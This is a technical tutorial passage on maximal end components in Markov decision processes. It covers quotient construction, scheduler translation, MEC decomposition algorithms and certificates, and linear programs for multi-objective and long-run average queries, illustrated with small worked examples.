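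The random outcome may take the system off this path, but never out of the component, because the component is closed. The scheduler can therefore keep trying, and by the same argument as for absorbing targets, the system eventually reaches u with probability 1. For example, if a faulty door between the rooms opened only one time in ten, the robot would still get through with probability 1.

From any state of an end component, a scheduler can therefore leave through any of the exits or stay forever. Because the options are the same in every state, the states can be merged as long as a query depends only on where the run ends up.

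### Building the quotient

*Foundations of probability-raising causality in Markov decision processes* (Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek, 2022) defines the MEC quotient in a way that suits joint queries. The basic construction goes back to de Alfaro's work in the late 1990s. For the robot, the construction works as follows.

1. Find the maximal end components. Goal, crash and stuck can stay as they are, since they are already absorbing, which leaves the component {p, q}.
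2. Replace the component with a single new state m. Every transition that used to lead to p or q now leads to m. The robot started in p, so m is the new initial state.
3. Delete the actions inside the component and keep the others. The two moves disappear, and m has both the short and the long route. (If two rooms used the same name for different exits, one would first rename them.)
4. Give m a new action, "stay", which leads with probability 1 to a new absorbing state called "inside".

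The result has just one decision:

| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| m | short | goal 0.9, crash 0.1 |
| m | long | goal 0.7, stuck 0.3 |
| m | stay | inside 1 |

An exit may lead back into the component. For example, if the short route returned the robot to p with probability 0.2, "short" would lead from m back to m with probability 0.2. The robot still eventually leaves the component with probability 1 if it keeps trying.

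Apart from its absorbing states, the quotient has no end components. Suppose it had another one, D. The action "stay" can't belong to D, since it leads to a state that the system never leaves. If we undo the merging by adding to D's actions the inner actions of every MEC that D contains as a merged state, the resulting set is closed, and a scheduler can travel between any two of its states. The set is therefore an end component of the original MDP and lies within some MEC, so D's actions are inner actions of that MEC. But step 3 deleted all such actions, so D cannot exist.

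Every scheduler of the quotient therefore reaches an absorbing state with probability 1, after a finite expected number of steps. The optimality equation for the goal becomes x(m) = max(0.9, 0.7, 0), which has only one solution. In *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify that, in general, the smallest and largest solutions agree once preprocessing has dealt with the end components.

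### Recording what happens during a stay

Versions of the quotient differ in how they represent a run that stays in a MEC. The 2022 definition uses one absorbing state for all MECs. In 2024 Baier and colleagues gave each MEC its own absorbing state, so that a constraint can depend on which MEC the run stays in. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) instead labels each absorbing state with a set of requirements, and connects a MEC to that state only if a run can satisfy all of the requirements by staying in the MEC. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) also gives the "stay" action only to some MECs.

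The self-stabilising protocol of Israeli and Jalfon, which Gerlach and colleagues study, shows why such labels are useful. Processes in a ring hold tokens. At each step a scheduler picks a process that has a token, and the process passes it to its left or right neighbour with equal probability. Tokens that meet merge into one. With three processes, the three states with a single token form the only MEC, and it has no exit. The quotient merges these three states into one, whose "stay" action has a label recording that the second and third processes each hold the token infinitely often.

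If the third process is faulty and never passes the token on, the system still reaches a state with a single token with probability 1, so the usual correctness check doesn't detect the fault. But the only MEC is now the state in which the third process has the token, and the label for staying there no longer includes the second process. The probability that the second process holds the token infinitely often drops from 1 in the working protocol to 0 in the faulty one.

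### Turning safety into reachability

Under every scheduler, a run of the robot's quotient ends in goal, crash, stuck or inside with probability 1. Avoiding a crash therefore means reaching one of the other three states:

Pr(avoid crash) = Pr(reach goal, stuck or inside).

Similarly, not getting stuck means reaching goal, crash or inside. Each safety constraint becomes a reachability constraint with a lower bound, and the target sets may overlap.

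Without "inside", this conversion would fail because a run that stays in the rooms forever avoids a crash without reaching any absorbing state. If the dangerous states are not absorbing, each state must also record whether the run has already visited a dangerous one. Baier and colleagues add this record before building the quotient.

### Why the original and the quotient agree

The 2022 paper by Baier and colleagues proves that for every scheduler of the original MDP, some scheduler of the quotient reaches each of the original absorbing states with the same probability, and vice versa. The quotient scheduler's probability of reaching "inside" equals the original scheduler's probability of staying in the end component forever.

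The proof uses the summary of a run, which is the run with every stretch inside a MEC replaced by the merged state. If the robot moves from p to q and back and then reaches the goal by the short route, the summary is m, short, goal.

**From the quotient to the original.** Let T be a scheduler of the quotient. Outside the MECs, the original scheduler copies T. When the run enters a MEC, the scheduler draws one of T's options in the merged state, with T's probabilities for the current summary, and remembers the result. If it draws an exit, it steers the run to that exit and takes it. If it draws "stay", it uses only inner actions from then on.

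The scheduler reaches the chosen exit with probability 1, so it leaves by each exit with the probability that T chooses it. The exit action then leads to the next state with the same probabilities in both systems. Every finite summary therefore has the same probability in both. Adding the probabilities of all summaries that end in the goal shows that the two schedulers reach the goal with the same probability. The same argument applies to the other absorbing states.

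**From the original to the quotient.** Now let S be a scheduler of the original, with any amount of memory. Write Pr(h) for the probability that the summary of a run under S begins with h, where h ends in a merged state. The quotient's scheduler T chooses exit e with probability

T(e | h) = Pr(h, and S next leaves by e) / Pr(h)

and "stay" with probability

T(stay | h) = Pr(h, and S never leaves again) / Pr(h).

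These options cover everything S can do, so they add up to 1. At states outside the MECs, T chooses each action with its conditional probability under S in the same way. If Pr(h) = 0, the choice does not matter. (The formula printed in the 2022 paper leaves out the division by Pr(h). The proof needs it, since otherwise the options would add up to Pr(h) instead of 1.)

Suppose h has the same probability under T as under S. The probability that T continues h with exit e and next state t is then

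Pr(h) · T(e | h) · P(e, t) = Pr(h, and S next leaves by e) · P(e, t),

where P(e, t) is the probability that e leads to t. The right side is the probability of the same continuation under S. Since the two schedulers agree at the start, they agree on every longer summary by induction, and therefore on every absorbing state.

This direction works even when S has infinite expected visits. In the earlier example, the drone grew ever less likely to fly direct and shuttled forever with probability 1/2. In the quotient, its scheduler becomes a single decision between "direct" and "stay", each with probability 1/2.

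The equivalence covers only where runs end, not quantities that build up inside a component. For example, if each move used some battery power, the quotient would leave out the power used inside the component because it deletes those moves. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) states that merging an end component is in general justified for rewards only if every action inside it has reward 0.

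### Solving the two queries

Let y1, y2 and y3 be the expected numbers of times that the scheduler chooses "short", "long" and "stay" in m. The robot never returns to m, so these are simply probabilities. For the ambitious query, the linear program is

- y1 + y2 + y3 = 1
- 0.9·y1 + 0.7·y2 ≥ 0.75 (goal)
- 0.9·y1 + y2 + y3 ≥ 0.96 (no crash)
- y1, y2, y3 ≥ 0

Since the variables add up to 1, the left side of the crash constraint equals 1 − 0.1·y1, so y1 can be at most 0.4. If the robot never chooses to stay, the goal constraint becomes 0.7 + 0.2·y1 ≥ 0.75, so y1 must be at least 0.25. The robot can therefore meet both constraints by taking the short route with any probability from 0.25 to 0.4 and the long route otherwise. With y1 = 0.3, it reaches the goal with probability 0.76 and crashes with probability 0.03.

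Even with y1 = 0.4, the long route needs a probability of at least 0.39/0.7, or about 0.557, which leaves at most 0.043 for "stay".

For the cautious query, the goal bound drops to 0.35 and the program gains the constraint

y1 + 0.7·y2 + y3 ≥ 1 (never stuck).

The left side equals 1 − 0.3·y2, so y2 must be 0. The crash constraint still requires y1 ≤ 0.4, and the goal constraint now requires y1 ≥ 0.35/0.9, or about 0.389. The robot must therefore stay forever with probability between 0.6 and about 0.611. If it takes the short route with probability 0.4 and stays otherwise, it reaches the goal with probability 0.36, crashes with probability 0.04 and never gets stuck. Without the "stay" action, y1 would have to be 1, and the program would wrongly reject the query.

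This scheduler is memoryless in the quotient, but no memoryless scheduler can meet the cautious query in the original system. Let r be the probability of taking the short route on each visit to p.

- If r = 0, the robot either never reaches the goal or has to use the long route, which can leave it stuck.
- If r = 1, it crashes with probability 0.1.
- If r is between 0 and 1, it visits q with positive probability, so it must never take the long route there. It then returns to p every time. The probability of declining the short route n times is (1 − r)^n, which shrinks to zero, so it takes the route eventually and again crashes with probability 0.1.

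This is consistent with the theorem that memory adds nothing when targets are absorbing. The robot needs to stay in the rooms forever with probability about 0.6, and only the quotient has an absorbing state that represents staying there.

One bit of memory is enough in the original MDP. On its first visit to p, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.4. Otherwise it moves to q, and from then on it only moves back and forth.

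### Translating the scheduler back

The scheduler used in the equivalence proof has to remember which exit it drew. In a large component, this could require as many memory values as there are exits. Baier and colleagues give a construction in their 2024 paper, which appeared as a journal article in 2025, that needs only two memory values for the whole system. It starts from a memoryless scheduler of the quotient and has three parts:

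1. A staying scheduler chooses each inner action of the component with positive probability and never leaves.
2. A leaving scheduler leaves with probability 1 and uses the exits in the required proportions.
3. On each entry to the component, a biased coin decides which of the two to follow. It selects the leaving scheduler with the probability that the quotient's scheduler leaves the merged state.

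The two memory values record the result of the coin toss. For the cautious query, the coin selects the leaving scheduler with probability 0.4, and that scheduler always takes the short route.

The leaving scheduler is harder to construct when there are several exits. It must be memoryless, so at each state s it exits with some fixed probability λ(s) and otherwise takes an inner action at random. Setting λ(s) equal to the desired share of exits from s generally fails, because the scheduler visits some states more often than others.

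Let μ(s) be the desired share of exits from s, δ(s) the probability of entering the component at s, and x(s) the expected number of visits to s before leaving. Of the x(u) visits to a state u, μ(u) end with an exit and the other x(u) − μ(u) continue inside. Hence

x(s) = δ(s) + Σ_u (x(u) − μ(u)) · P(u, s),

where P(u, s) is the probability that the random inner action moves from u to s. After solving these equations, one sets λ(s) = μ(s)/x(s).

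Baier and colleagues work through an example with two states, s3 and s4. The quotient's scheduler stays with probability 1/4, leaves from s3 with probability 1/4 and leaves from s4 with probability 1/2. Given that it leaves, the shares are therefore 1/3 and 2/3. The run enters at s3, and the inner actions alternate between the two states, so the equations are

- x(s3) = 1 + x(s4) − 2/3
- x(s4) = x(s3) − 1/3

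Both give x(s3) = x(s4) + 1/3. This leaves one number free, which is how long the run stays before it leaves. Choosing x(s3) = 2 gives x(s4) = 5/3 and the published exit probabilities, λ(s3) = 1/6 and λ(s4) = 2/5.

We can check them by following one round from s3. The run exits there with probability 1/6. With probability 5/6 · 2/5 = 1/3, it moves to s4 and exits there. With probability 5/6 · 3/5 = 1/2, it returns to s3 and starts again. A round therefore ends in an exit with probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and dividing the two exit probabilities by 1/2 gives 1/3 and 2/3, as required.

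Choosing x(s3) = 1 gives the simpler values 1/3 and 1. The run then exits from s3 with probability 1/3 and otherwise moves to s4 and exits there immediately. This produces the same shares with less movement between the two states.

The equations always have a solution. They sum to an identity because the entry and exit probabilities each total 1, and since the component is connected, this is the only dependence among them. Adding any multiple of the component's long-run frequencies to a solution gives another solution. These frequencies are all positive, so a large enough multiple makes every x(s) at least μ(s), which keeps each λ(s) between 0 and 1.

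If runs can enter the component at several states, δ weights each state by how often runs enter there. The exit shares are then correct overall, although runs that enter at one state may use the exits in different proportions.

The coin is necessary only if the quotient's scheduler sometimes leaves a component and sometimes stays in it. The robot needs no memory for the ambitious query, because it can take the short route at p with probability 0.3 and otherwise move to q and take the long route. If the quotient's scheduler is also deterministic, Gerlach and colleagues use a simpler translation, in which the scheduler either travels to the chosen exit and takes it or stays in the component forever. The resulting scheduler for the original MDP is memoryless and deterministic.

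In a footnote, Baier and colleagues justify the extra memory by stating that a memoryless scheduler either leaves a MEC with probability 1 or stays in it with probability 1. This holds for the robot but can fail if a MEC contains a smaller end component. Suppose the robot could also wait in q. A memoryless scheduler could then meet the cautious query by taking the short route at p with probability 0.4 and otherwise moving to q and waiting there forever. The construction with the coin is still correct in such cases, but it may use more memory than necessary.

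The translation is fast in practice. In the team's experiments on reachability and safety queries, computing a scheduler for the original MDP took 0.04 to 0.57 seconds on average for models with 400 to 14,727 states.

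## Finding the maximal end components and proving that none was missed

The quotient depends on a correct list of maximal end components. If a program misses a component, such as the robot's two rooms, the loop and the false solutions it causes stay in the model. If it merges states that do not form an end component, the quotient contains choices that no scheduler has in the original MDP.

The second mistake is easy to make even with three states:

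| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | go | s1 0.5, s2 0.5 |
| s1 | back | s0 1 |
| s1 | loop | s1 1 |
| s2 | loop | s2 1 |

The system can move from s0 to s1 and back, but {s0, s1} is not an end component. The only action in s0 leads to s2 with probability 0.5, and the system cannot return from s2. If we merged s0 and s1, we would wrongly conclude that a scheduler starting in s0 can avoid s2 with probability 1. The highest probability it can achieve is 0.5, by looping in s1 if the system gets there.

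The set {s0, s1} is a strongly connected component (SCC) but not an end component. An SCC is a maximal set of states with a path from each state to every other, so a state that lies on no loop with other states is an SCC by itself. The paths make it possible for the system to stay in the set, but in an end component the scheduler can guarantee that it stays.

### The standard algorithm

The usual method starts from the SCCs and removes whatever prevents them from being end components.

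1. Draw an arrow from s to t whenever some remaining action may lead from s to t, and split this graph into SCCs.
2. Delete every action that may lead out of its SCC.
3. Delete every state that has no actions left and every action that may lead to a deleted state, until there are no more of either.
4. If steps 2 and 3 deleted anything, return to step 1. Otherwise each remaining SCC, with its remaining actions, is a MEC.

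In the example, the first round finds the SCCs {s0, s1} and {s2}. The action "go" may lead from s0 to s2, so step 2 deletes it. This leaves s0 without actions, so step 3 deletes s0 and then "back", which leads to s0. The second round finds {s1} and {s2}, each with its loop, and deletes nothing, so these are the two MECs.

The algorithm is correct because it never deletes any part of an end component. Suppose an end component E is still complete at the start of a round. Its states have paths to each other, so they all lie in one SCC. Its actions lead only to states in E, so none leaves that SCC, and step 2 keeps them all. Step 3 deletes nothing from E, because every state in E still has an action and no action of E leads to a deleted state. E is therefore still complete at the start of the next round, and so on until the algorithm stops.

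At that point no action can leave its SCC and every state has an action, so each remaining SCC is an end component. Each is also maximal, because no part of a larger end component would have been removed, and all of it would have to lie within a single SCC.

### Many end components, few maximal ones

The algorithm never lists the end components one by one, which could take exponential time. Baier and colleagues use an MDP with a hub and n spokes in one of their 2025 proofs. The hub has one action leading to each spoke and one that loops back to the hub, and each spoke has a single action that returns to the hub. Every set of states that contains the hub forms an end component, so 20 spokes give more than a million. They all lie inside one MEC, the whole MDP, which the algorithm finds in its first round.

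Maximal end components (MECs) never overlap, so a Markov decision process has at most as many MECs as states. Searching among the smaller end components can be much harder. Baier and colleagues treat each spoke as a logical variable that is true if the component contains it. They use this to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some end component meets several requirements on which states it includes or leaves out.

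Finding the MECs takes polynomial time. Let n be the number of states and m the number of arrows in the graph. A depth-first search finds the SCCs in time proportional to n + m. Another round can delete something only if the previous one deleted a state or an SCC has since split, because otherwise step 2 has already removed every action that leaves its SCC. At most n − 1 splits and n deletions can occur, so the number of rounds is at most proportional to n. If the graph has at least as many arrows as states, the total time is at most proportional to n·m, written O(n·m).

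### Only possible transitions matter

The four steps depend only on whether each probability is zero. *Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes, without loss of generality, that every random step is uniform.

Suppose "go" led to s1 with probability 0.999 and to s2 with probability 0.001. A scheduler that always returned from s1 would then visit s0 a thousand times on average, and in a short simulation {s0, s1} would look like an end component. The MECs would still be {s1} and {s2}. They would change only if the probability of reaching s2 were exactly 0, which would make {s0, s1} a MEC. Poor estimates of the probabilities are therefore enough to find the right MECs if the model includes every possible transition and no impossible ones, but rounding a tiny probability down to zero can change the result.

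In robust models, each step has a set of allowed probability distributions. Some distributions may keep the system inside a group of states while others let it leave, so there is no single graph to search. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) adapts the algorithm to this setting. The MECs are still disjoint and the algorithm still takes polynomial time, but it has to solve up to O(n³) linear programs.

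### Faster algorithms

The standard algorithm spends much of its time recomputing SCCs that have hardly changed. Researchers have reduced this cost in several ways. (Their papers often use separate vertices for choices and random steps, so n and m below count the vertices and edges of that graph.)

*An O(n^2) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games* (2011) includes an O(n²)-time MEC algorithm, an improvement for graphs with many edges. In *Faster and dynamic algorithms for maximal end-component decomposition and related graph problems*, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2011) combined SCC computation with depth-first searches that advance in lockstep. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) gives a bound of O(m·k·log n) for graphs of low treewidth k (roughly, graphs that resemble trees).

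The 2019 algorithm of Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues lowered the general bound from O(m·n^(2/3)) to nearly linear. It looks for bottom SCCs, which are SCCs that no edge leaves. A bottom SCC that contains an edge is always an MEC. The algorithm removes each bottom SCC together with every state from which the scheduler cannot rule out reaching it. In the three-state example, {s2} is a bottom SCC. The algorithm removes it along with s0, whose only action may lead to s2, and then finds {s1}. A randomised data structure tracks the SCCs as edges are removed, in O(m·log⁴ n) expected time over the whole run.

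This bound is less impressive at practical sizes, because log⁴ n is smaller than n^(2/3) only when n exceeds about 600 million, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants.

Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues left open whether deterministic algorithms could also improve on the older bounds. The only randomised part of their 2019 algorithm is its data structure. *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs* (2024) later gave a deterministic way to maintain SCCs under edge deletions, in time m multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of m. Using it in the 2019 algorithm should remove the randomness while keeping a similar running time.

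Symbolic algorithms store whole sets of states in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram, and their running time is measured in set operations. *Symbolic Algorithms for Graphs and Markov Decision Processes with Fairness Objectives* (2018) gives a bound of O(n²) operations for the basic method and O(n√m) for a lockstep method. *Symbolic Time and Space Tradeoffs for Probabilistic Verification* (2021) reduces this to about n^1.5 operations but stores more sets at once.

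Algorithms with better bounds have not run faster in practice. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, compared their algorithm with the basic and lockstep methods on 368 benchmark models, with a four-minute limit per model. The lockstep method solved 128 models and the basic method solved 149. INTERLEAVE solved 168, although it has the same O(n²) bound as the basic method. On the models that both INTERLEAVE and the basic method solved, INTERLEAVE was 3.81 times as fast on average, but it was slower on 24 models.

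INTERLEAVE saves time by deleting actions before it has found all the SCCs. It picks a state and computes the set F of all states reachable from it. An action that may lead into F from outside cannot belong to an end component, because there is no path back out of F, so the algorithm deletes it. If the algorithm starts from s2 in the example, then F = {s2} and it deletes "go" immediately. The basic method would first compute {s0, s1} as an SCC and then split it.

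### A certificate for the decomposition

A program that computes MECs may contain bugs, so a user may want evidence that its answer is right. Baier and colleagues' 2025 certificate consists of a few whole numbers for each state or group of states, which anyone can check against the MDP's transitions.

The program returns a partition of the states in which each MEC is one part and each state outside all MECs is a part by itself. The certificate must show that every part is strongly connected and that no end component contains states from more than one part.

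For connectedness, each part D has a root state with two labels, f and b, both equal to 0. Every other state s in D must satisfy two conditions:

- Some action in s that cannot leave D may lead to a state in D with a smaller f.
- Some state in D with a smaller b has an action that cannot leave D and may lead to s.

From any state, following decreasing values of f leads to the root, and tracing b backwards gives a path from the root to that state. For the robot's rooms, p can be the root and q can have f = b = 1. No labels work for {s0, s1}, because s0 has no action that is certain to stay in the set. A part with only one state is its own root, and the checker only looks for an action that returns to it with probability 1. If there is none, the state belongs to no MEC.

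These labels alone would not reveal a missed component. A faulty program could list the robot's rooms as two separate parts, and each would pass as a single state. The certificate therefore also gives each part a rank r, a whole number. For every action a in a state s that may leave its part,

r(part of s) ≥ 1 + the smallest rank among the parts that a may lead to.

In other words, every action that may leave its part has some chance of reaching a lower rank. The correct partition of the three-state example is {s0}, {s1} and {s2}, and the ranks s2 = 1, s0 = 2 and s1 = 3 satisfy the condition:

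- "Go" may lead from s0 to s1 or s2, and 2 ≥ 1 + min(3, 1).
- "Back" leads from s1 to s0, and 3 ≥ 1 + 2.
- The loops never leave their parts, so they need no check.

Suppose that some end component E contained states from several parts. Take one of those parts with the lowest rank. Since E is strongly connected, one of its actions can leave this part, and that action can also lead to a part of lower rank. E is closed, so it would contain a state there too, which contradicts the choice of the lowest rank. Every end component therefore lies within one part. If the robot's rooms were separate parts, the two moves would require r(p) ≥ 1 + r(q) and r(q) ≥ 1 + r(p), which is impossible.

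### Why breadth-first search is enough

The program can compute f and b by breadth-first search from the root, following transitions backwards for f and forwards for b. It finds the ranks by a similar search that starts with the parts no action can leave, which get rank 1. A part gets the next rank once every action that leaves it may lead to a part that already has a rank. In the example, s2 gets its rank first, then s0, then s1. If the search stops before every part has a rank, each part without one has an action that leaves it but leads only to parts without ranks. A scheduler could keep choosing such actions forever, so the program must have missed an end component.

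Earlier certificates showed maximality with expected rewards instead of ranks, and a program had to compute these by linear programming or value iteration. The difference is visible if each move between parts earns a reward of 1. The largest expected total before the run settles in one part is 0 from s2, and the other two values satisfy

- e(s0) = 1 + 0.5 · e(s1)
- e(s1) = 1 + e(s0)

so e(s0) = 3 and e(s1) = 4. If "go" reaches s2 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, these values rise to 1,999 and 2,000, while the ranks stay at 2 and 3. Finite expected rewards do show that no scheduler can keep moving between parts forever, but they also measure how long the moving can last. The certificate only needs to show that it must end, and this depends on the graph alone.

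The certificate's size is linear in the size of the MDP. In tests on 167 models, producing the certificate added less than 25% to the running time for about 88% of them. For a few models, which had more than 15 million states or many MECs, the running time nearly doubled or the program exceeded its ten-minute limit.

### Verified software

One can prove the program correct once instead of checking each answer. Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich did this with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs* (2025). They describe the result as the first machine-checked correctness proof of a MEC algorithm. They then refined the abstract algorithm, proving each step correct, into low-level code that runs inside an existing model checker, mcsta.

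Their version saves work by recording bottom SCCs as MECs in each round and removing them. It counts a state with no actions left as a trivial MEC, so in the three-state example it would also list {s0}. The proof uses the invariant that, before and after every round, each MEC of the original system is either on the output list or still complete in the remaining graph. The algorithm stops because every non-empty graph has a bottom SCC, so each round removes at least one state.

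Verified software has often been too slow for practical use. The same team's *Fast Verified SCCs for Probabilistic Model Checking* reports that earlier verified programs for finding SCCs were orders of magnitude slower than unverified ones. On 61 models, the new verified MEC code ran about as fast as a C++ version that the team had optimised by hand, and only slightly slower than mcsta's own unverified code. The mcsta code used 8.2% more memory on average and crashed on one model that the verified code handled.

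Hartmanns and colleagues took some of these models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, which also supplied the models for the speed tests of INTERLEAVE and the measurements of certificate overhead. Its models rarely contain non-trivial MECs, although a model checker still has to search for them. The team therefore added models with more interesting end components, which makes their comparison a better guide to systems with many loops.

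The proof covers the search for MECs but not the mcsta code that then reorders the list of MECs and merges each one into a single state. A bug in that code could produce a wrong quotient from a correct list.

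## Two states that must both be revisited: long-run frequencies and memory

Some requirements concern what a run keeps doing rather than where it ends up. For example, a server may have to return to each of two clients infinitely often. Etessami and colleagues show with a tiny MDP that such requirements can call for both memory and randomness. Its essential part has two states, labelled P1 and P2:

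| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | stay | P1 |
| P1 | go | P2 |
| P2 | stay | P2 |

The query is whether some scheduler visits P1 infinitely often with positive probability and also visits P2 infinitely often with positive probability. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, even with probability 1.

A memoryless scheduler stays in P1 with the same probability q on every visit. If q = 1, the run never reaches P2. If q < 1, the run leaves P1 permanently with probability 1, just as the robot eventually took the short route. A deterministic scheduler also fails, because every action here has only one possible outcome. The scheduler therefore produces exactly one run, which either stays in P1 forever or leaves it.

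A scheduler that remembers one coin flip is enough. On the first visit to P1, it stays or goes with probability 1/2 each, and if it stays, it stays on every later visit too. Each state is then visited infinitely often with probability 1/2. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because no run visits both states infinitely often.

The MEC quotient also solves this query, since its extra action represents staying in P1 forever. But the quotient records only which end component a run stays in, while requirements on average power consumption or throughput depend on how the run divides its time there.

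### A program with two phases

We can express such requirements by giving each action a reward and taking a run's long-run average reward per step. If the reward is 1 for some actions and 0 for the others, this average is the share of steps on which the run takes a rewarded action.

The average may not converge. Suppose a run can switch freely between two states and spends 1 step in the first, 10 in the second, 100 in the first, and so on. The first state's share of the time then swings between about 0.09 and 0.91 forever. For lower bounds, the usual convention is to use the limit inferior, the lowest value that the average keeps coming back to, which is about 0.09 here.

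Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, give a linear program for bounds on several expected averages. It describes a scheduler with two phases. In the passing phase, the scheduler travels to the end components where it wants to settle. In the settled phase, it never leaves its current MEC and takes each action there with a fixed long-run frequency. The program has three kinds of variables:

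- y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the scheduler takes a in s during the passing phase.
- z(s) is the probability that the scheduler switches to the settled phase in s.
- x(s, a) is the long-run frequency of taking a in s, averaged over all runs.

All variables are at least 0. In the constraints below, t runs over all states and b over the actions available in t, and v_i is the bound on the average of reward r_i.

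- Passing flow, for each state s: start(s) + Σ_{t,b} P(t, b, s) · y(t, b) = Σ_a y(s, a) + z(s)
- Settling: the sum of z(s) over all states in MECs is 1.
- Transfer, for each MEC C: Σ_{s in C} z(s) = Σ_{(s,a) in C} x(s, a)
- Settled flow, for each state s: Σ_{t,b} P(t, b, s) · x(t, b) = Σ_a x(s, a)
- Bound, for each reward r_i: Σ_{s,a} r_i(s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ v_i

The passing flow is the balance equation for expected visits, with z(s) as an additional way out. The settled flow has no start term and no exit because it balances long-run frequencies. In the first T steps of any run, the numbers of arrivals in s and departures from s differ by at most one, so the difference divided by T goes to zero as T grows. The transfer constraint links the two phases. A run that settles in C spends all its time there in the long run, so the frequencies of C's actions add up to the probability of settling in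 C.

### Half the time in each state

Now suppose a scheduler for the example must spend at least half the time staying in P1 and at least half staying in P2, in expectation. The staying terms cancel in the passing flow, which leaves

- y(P1, go) + z(P1) = 1
- y(P1, go) = z(P2)

Each state with its "stay" action is a MEC, so the transfer constraints are z(P1) = x(P1, stay) and z(P2) = x(P2, stay). The settled flow at P1 forces x(P1, go) = 0, because a run cannot keep leaving a state it never returns to. The bounds require both staying frequencies to be at least 0.5, and they add up to 1, so each is exactly 0.5. So z(P1), z(P2) and y(P1, go) are also 0.5.

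To turn a solution into a scheduler, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *MULTIGAIN*, normalise each set of variables separately. On entering s in the passing phase, the scheduler settles with probability

z(s) / (z(s) + Σ_a y(s, a)).

This is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2 at P1 and 0.5/0.5 = 1 at P2, which reproduces the coin flip. If the scheduler does not settle, it picks its next action in proportion to y. Once settled, it picks actions in proportion to x.

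Suppose we add an action "return" from P2 to P1, so both states belong to one MEC. The frequencies x(P1, stay) = x(P2, stay) = 0.5 still satisfy the settled flow, but the transfer constraint now fixes only the sum z(P1) + z(P2). A solution with z(P1) = 1 would settle every run in P1, where the normalised frequencies make it stay forever. The tool therefore solves a second linear program, which keeps the frequencies and requires z(s) = Σ_a x(s, a) at every state of a MEC, so half the runs settle in each state.

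The 2011 paper proves that the program has a solution exactly when some scheduler, with any amount of memory, meets the bounds. For the passing phase, the proof gives every state an extra action for settling, much like "stay" in the quotient. The theorem on absorbing targets then shows that this phase needs no memory. In the settled phase, a scheduler's frequencies may not converge, so Brázdil and colleagues pick a sequence of times along which the frequencies do converge and use the limits as x. Two memory values, one for each phase, are therefore enough if the scheduler may update its memory at random.

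Memory can be necessary even for an approximate answer. In the original example, every memoryless scheduler gives averages of (1, 0) or (0, 1), so none achieves even 0.4 in both states. The example refuted Chatterjee's 2007 claim that memoryless schedulers can always come arbitrarily close.

### Averages over runs and averages on a run

The coin flip meets the bound of one half in each state, but no run divides its time equally, because half the runs spend all their time in P1 and the other half end up in P2 forever. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the bound is for.

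Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a file server that gives a user a connection of 2,000 kB per second with probability 0.2 and 20 kB per second otherwise. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which helps an operator plan total traffic. But no user gets that speed, and a user who needs at least 1,500 kB per second cares only about the 20% chance of getting the faster connection.

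An expectation bound limits the average over all runs. A satisfaction bound requires that, with at least a given probability, a run's own long-run average is high enough. With several rewards, a satisfaction bound can apply to all of them jointly or to each separately. In the example, with the coin flip, a run spends at least half its time in P1 with probability 1/2 and at least half in P2 with probability 1/2, so the separate bounds hold. However, the probability that a run does both is 0 under every scheduler.

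The gap between the two kinds of bound comes from runs that settle in different end components. Inside a single end component, if some scheduler achieves certain averages in expectation, another scheduler achieves them with probability 1. A joint satisfaction bound can therefore be checked in polynomial time. One solves a linear program for each maximal end component (MEC) to see whether its averages can meet the thresholds, then computes the highest probability of reaching a MEC where they can.

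### Two connected states and unlimited memory

The scheduler that achieves the averages on almost every run may need infinite memory. This can happen in the version of the example with the action "return" if we require that, with probability 1, a run spends half its time staying in P1 and half staying in P2. Steps that move between the states count towards neither share.

A scheduler with finite memory meets this requirement with probability 0. Together with the MDP, it forms a finite random process, so each run eventually keeps revisiting a fixed set of combinations of state and memory value. If this set includes both P1 and P2, the run moves between them with positive frequency, so the two staying shares add up to less than 1. If it includes only one of them, the shares are (1, 0) or (0, 1).

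A memoryless scheduler can still come arbitrarily close. If it moves with probability 0.02 at each step and stays otherwise, each staying share is 0.49. Halving the probability of moving halves the error.

To remove the error completely, the moves must become increasingly rare. The scheduler can simply work in rounds. In round k, it stays k times in P1, moves to P2, stays k times there and moves back. After n rounds it has taken n² + 3n steps, of which 2n were moves. Moves make up about 1.9% of the steps after 100 rounds and 0.2% after 1,000, and both staying shares approach 1/2. This scheduler needs no randomness, but it needs a counter that grows without limit.

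The general construction of Brázdil and colleagues similarly follows a sequence of memoryless schedulers with smaller and smaller errors, using each for so long that the earlier ones hardly affect the average. Infinite memory is needed only for the exact bound, since a memoryless scheduler can meet any achievable joint satisfaction bound if each required average is lowered by an arbitrarily small ε. By contrast, Etessami and colleagues note that finite memory and randomness suffice for every achievable query about visiting states infinitely often.

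### Both kinds of bound in one program

A designer may want both a high average across all runs and a guarantee for most individual runs. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives the example of a download service whose premium connections should average 10 Mbps, with 95% of them reaching at least 5 Mbps and 80% at least 8 Mbps.

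Their linear program sorts runs into classes by which thresholds they meet. With two rewards there are four classes: runs that meet both thresholds, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each class N has its own settling variables z_N and frequencies x_N, while all classes share the passing phase. If class N is supposed to meet the threshold c_i for reward i, then in every MEC C

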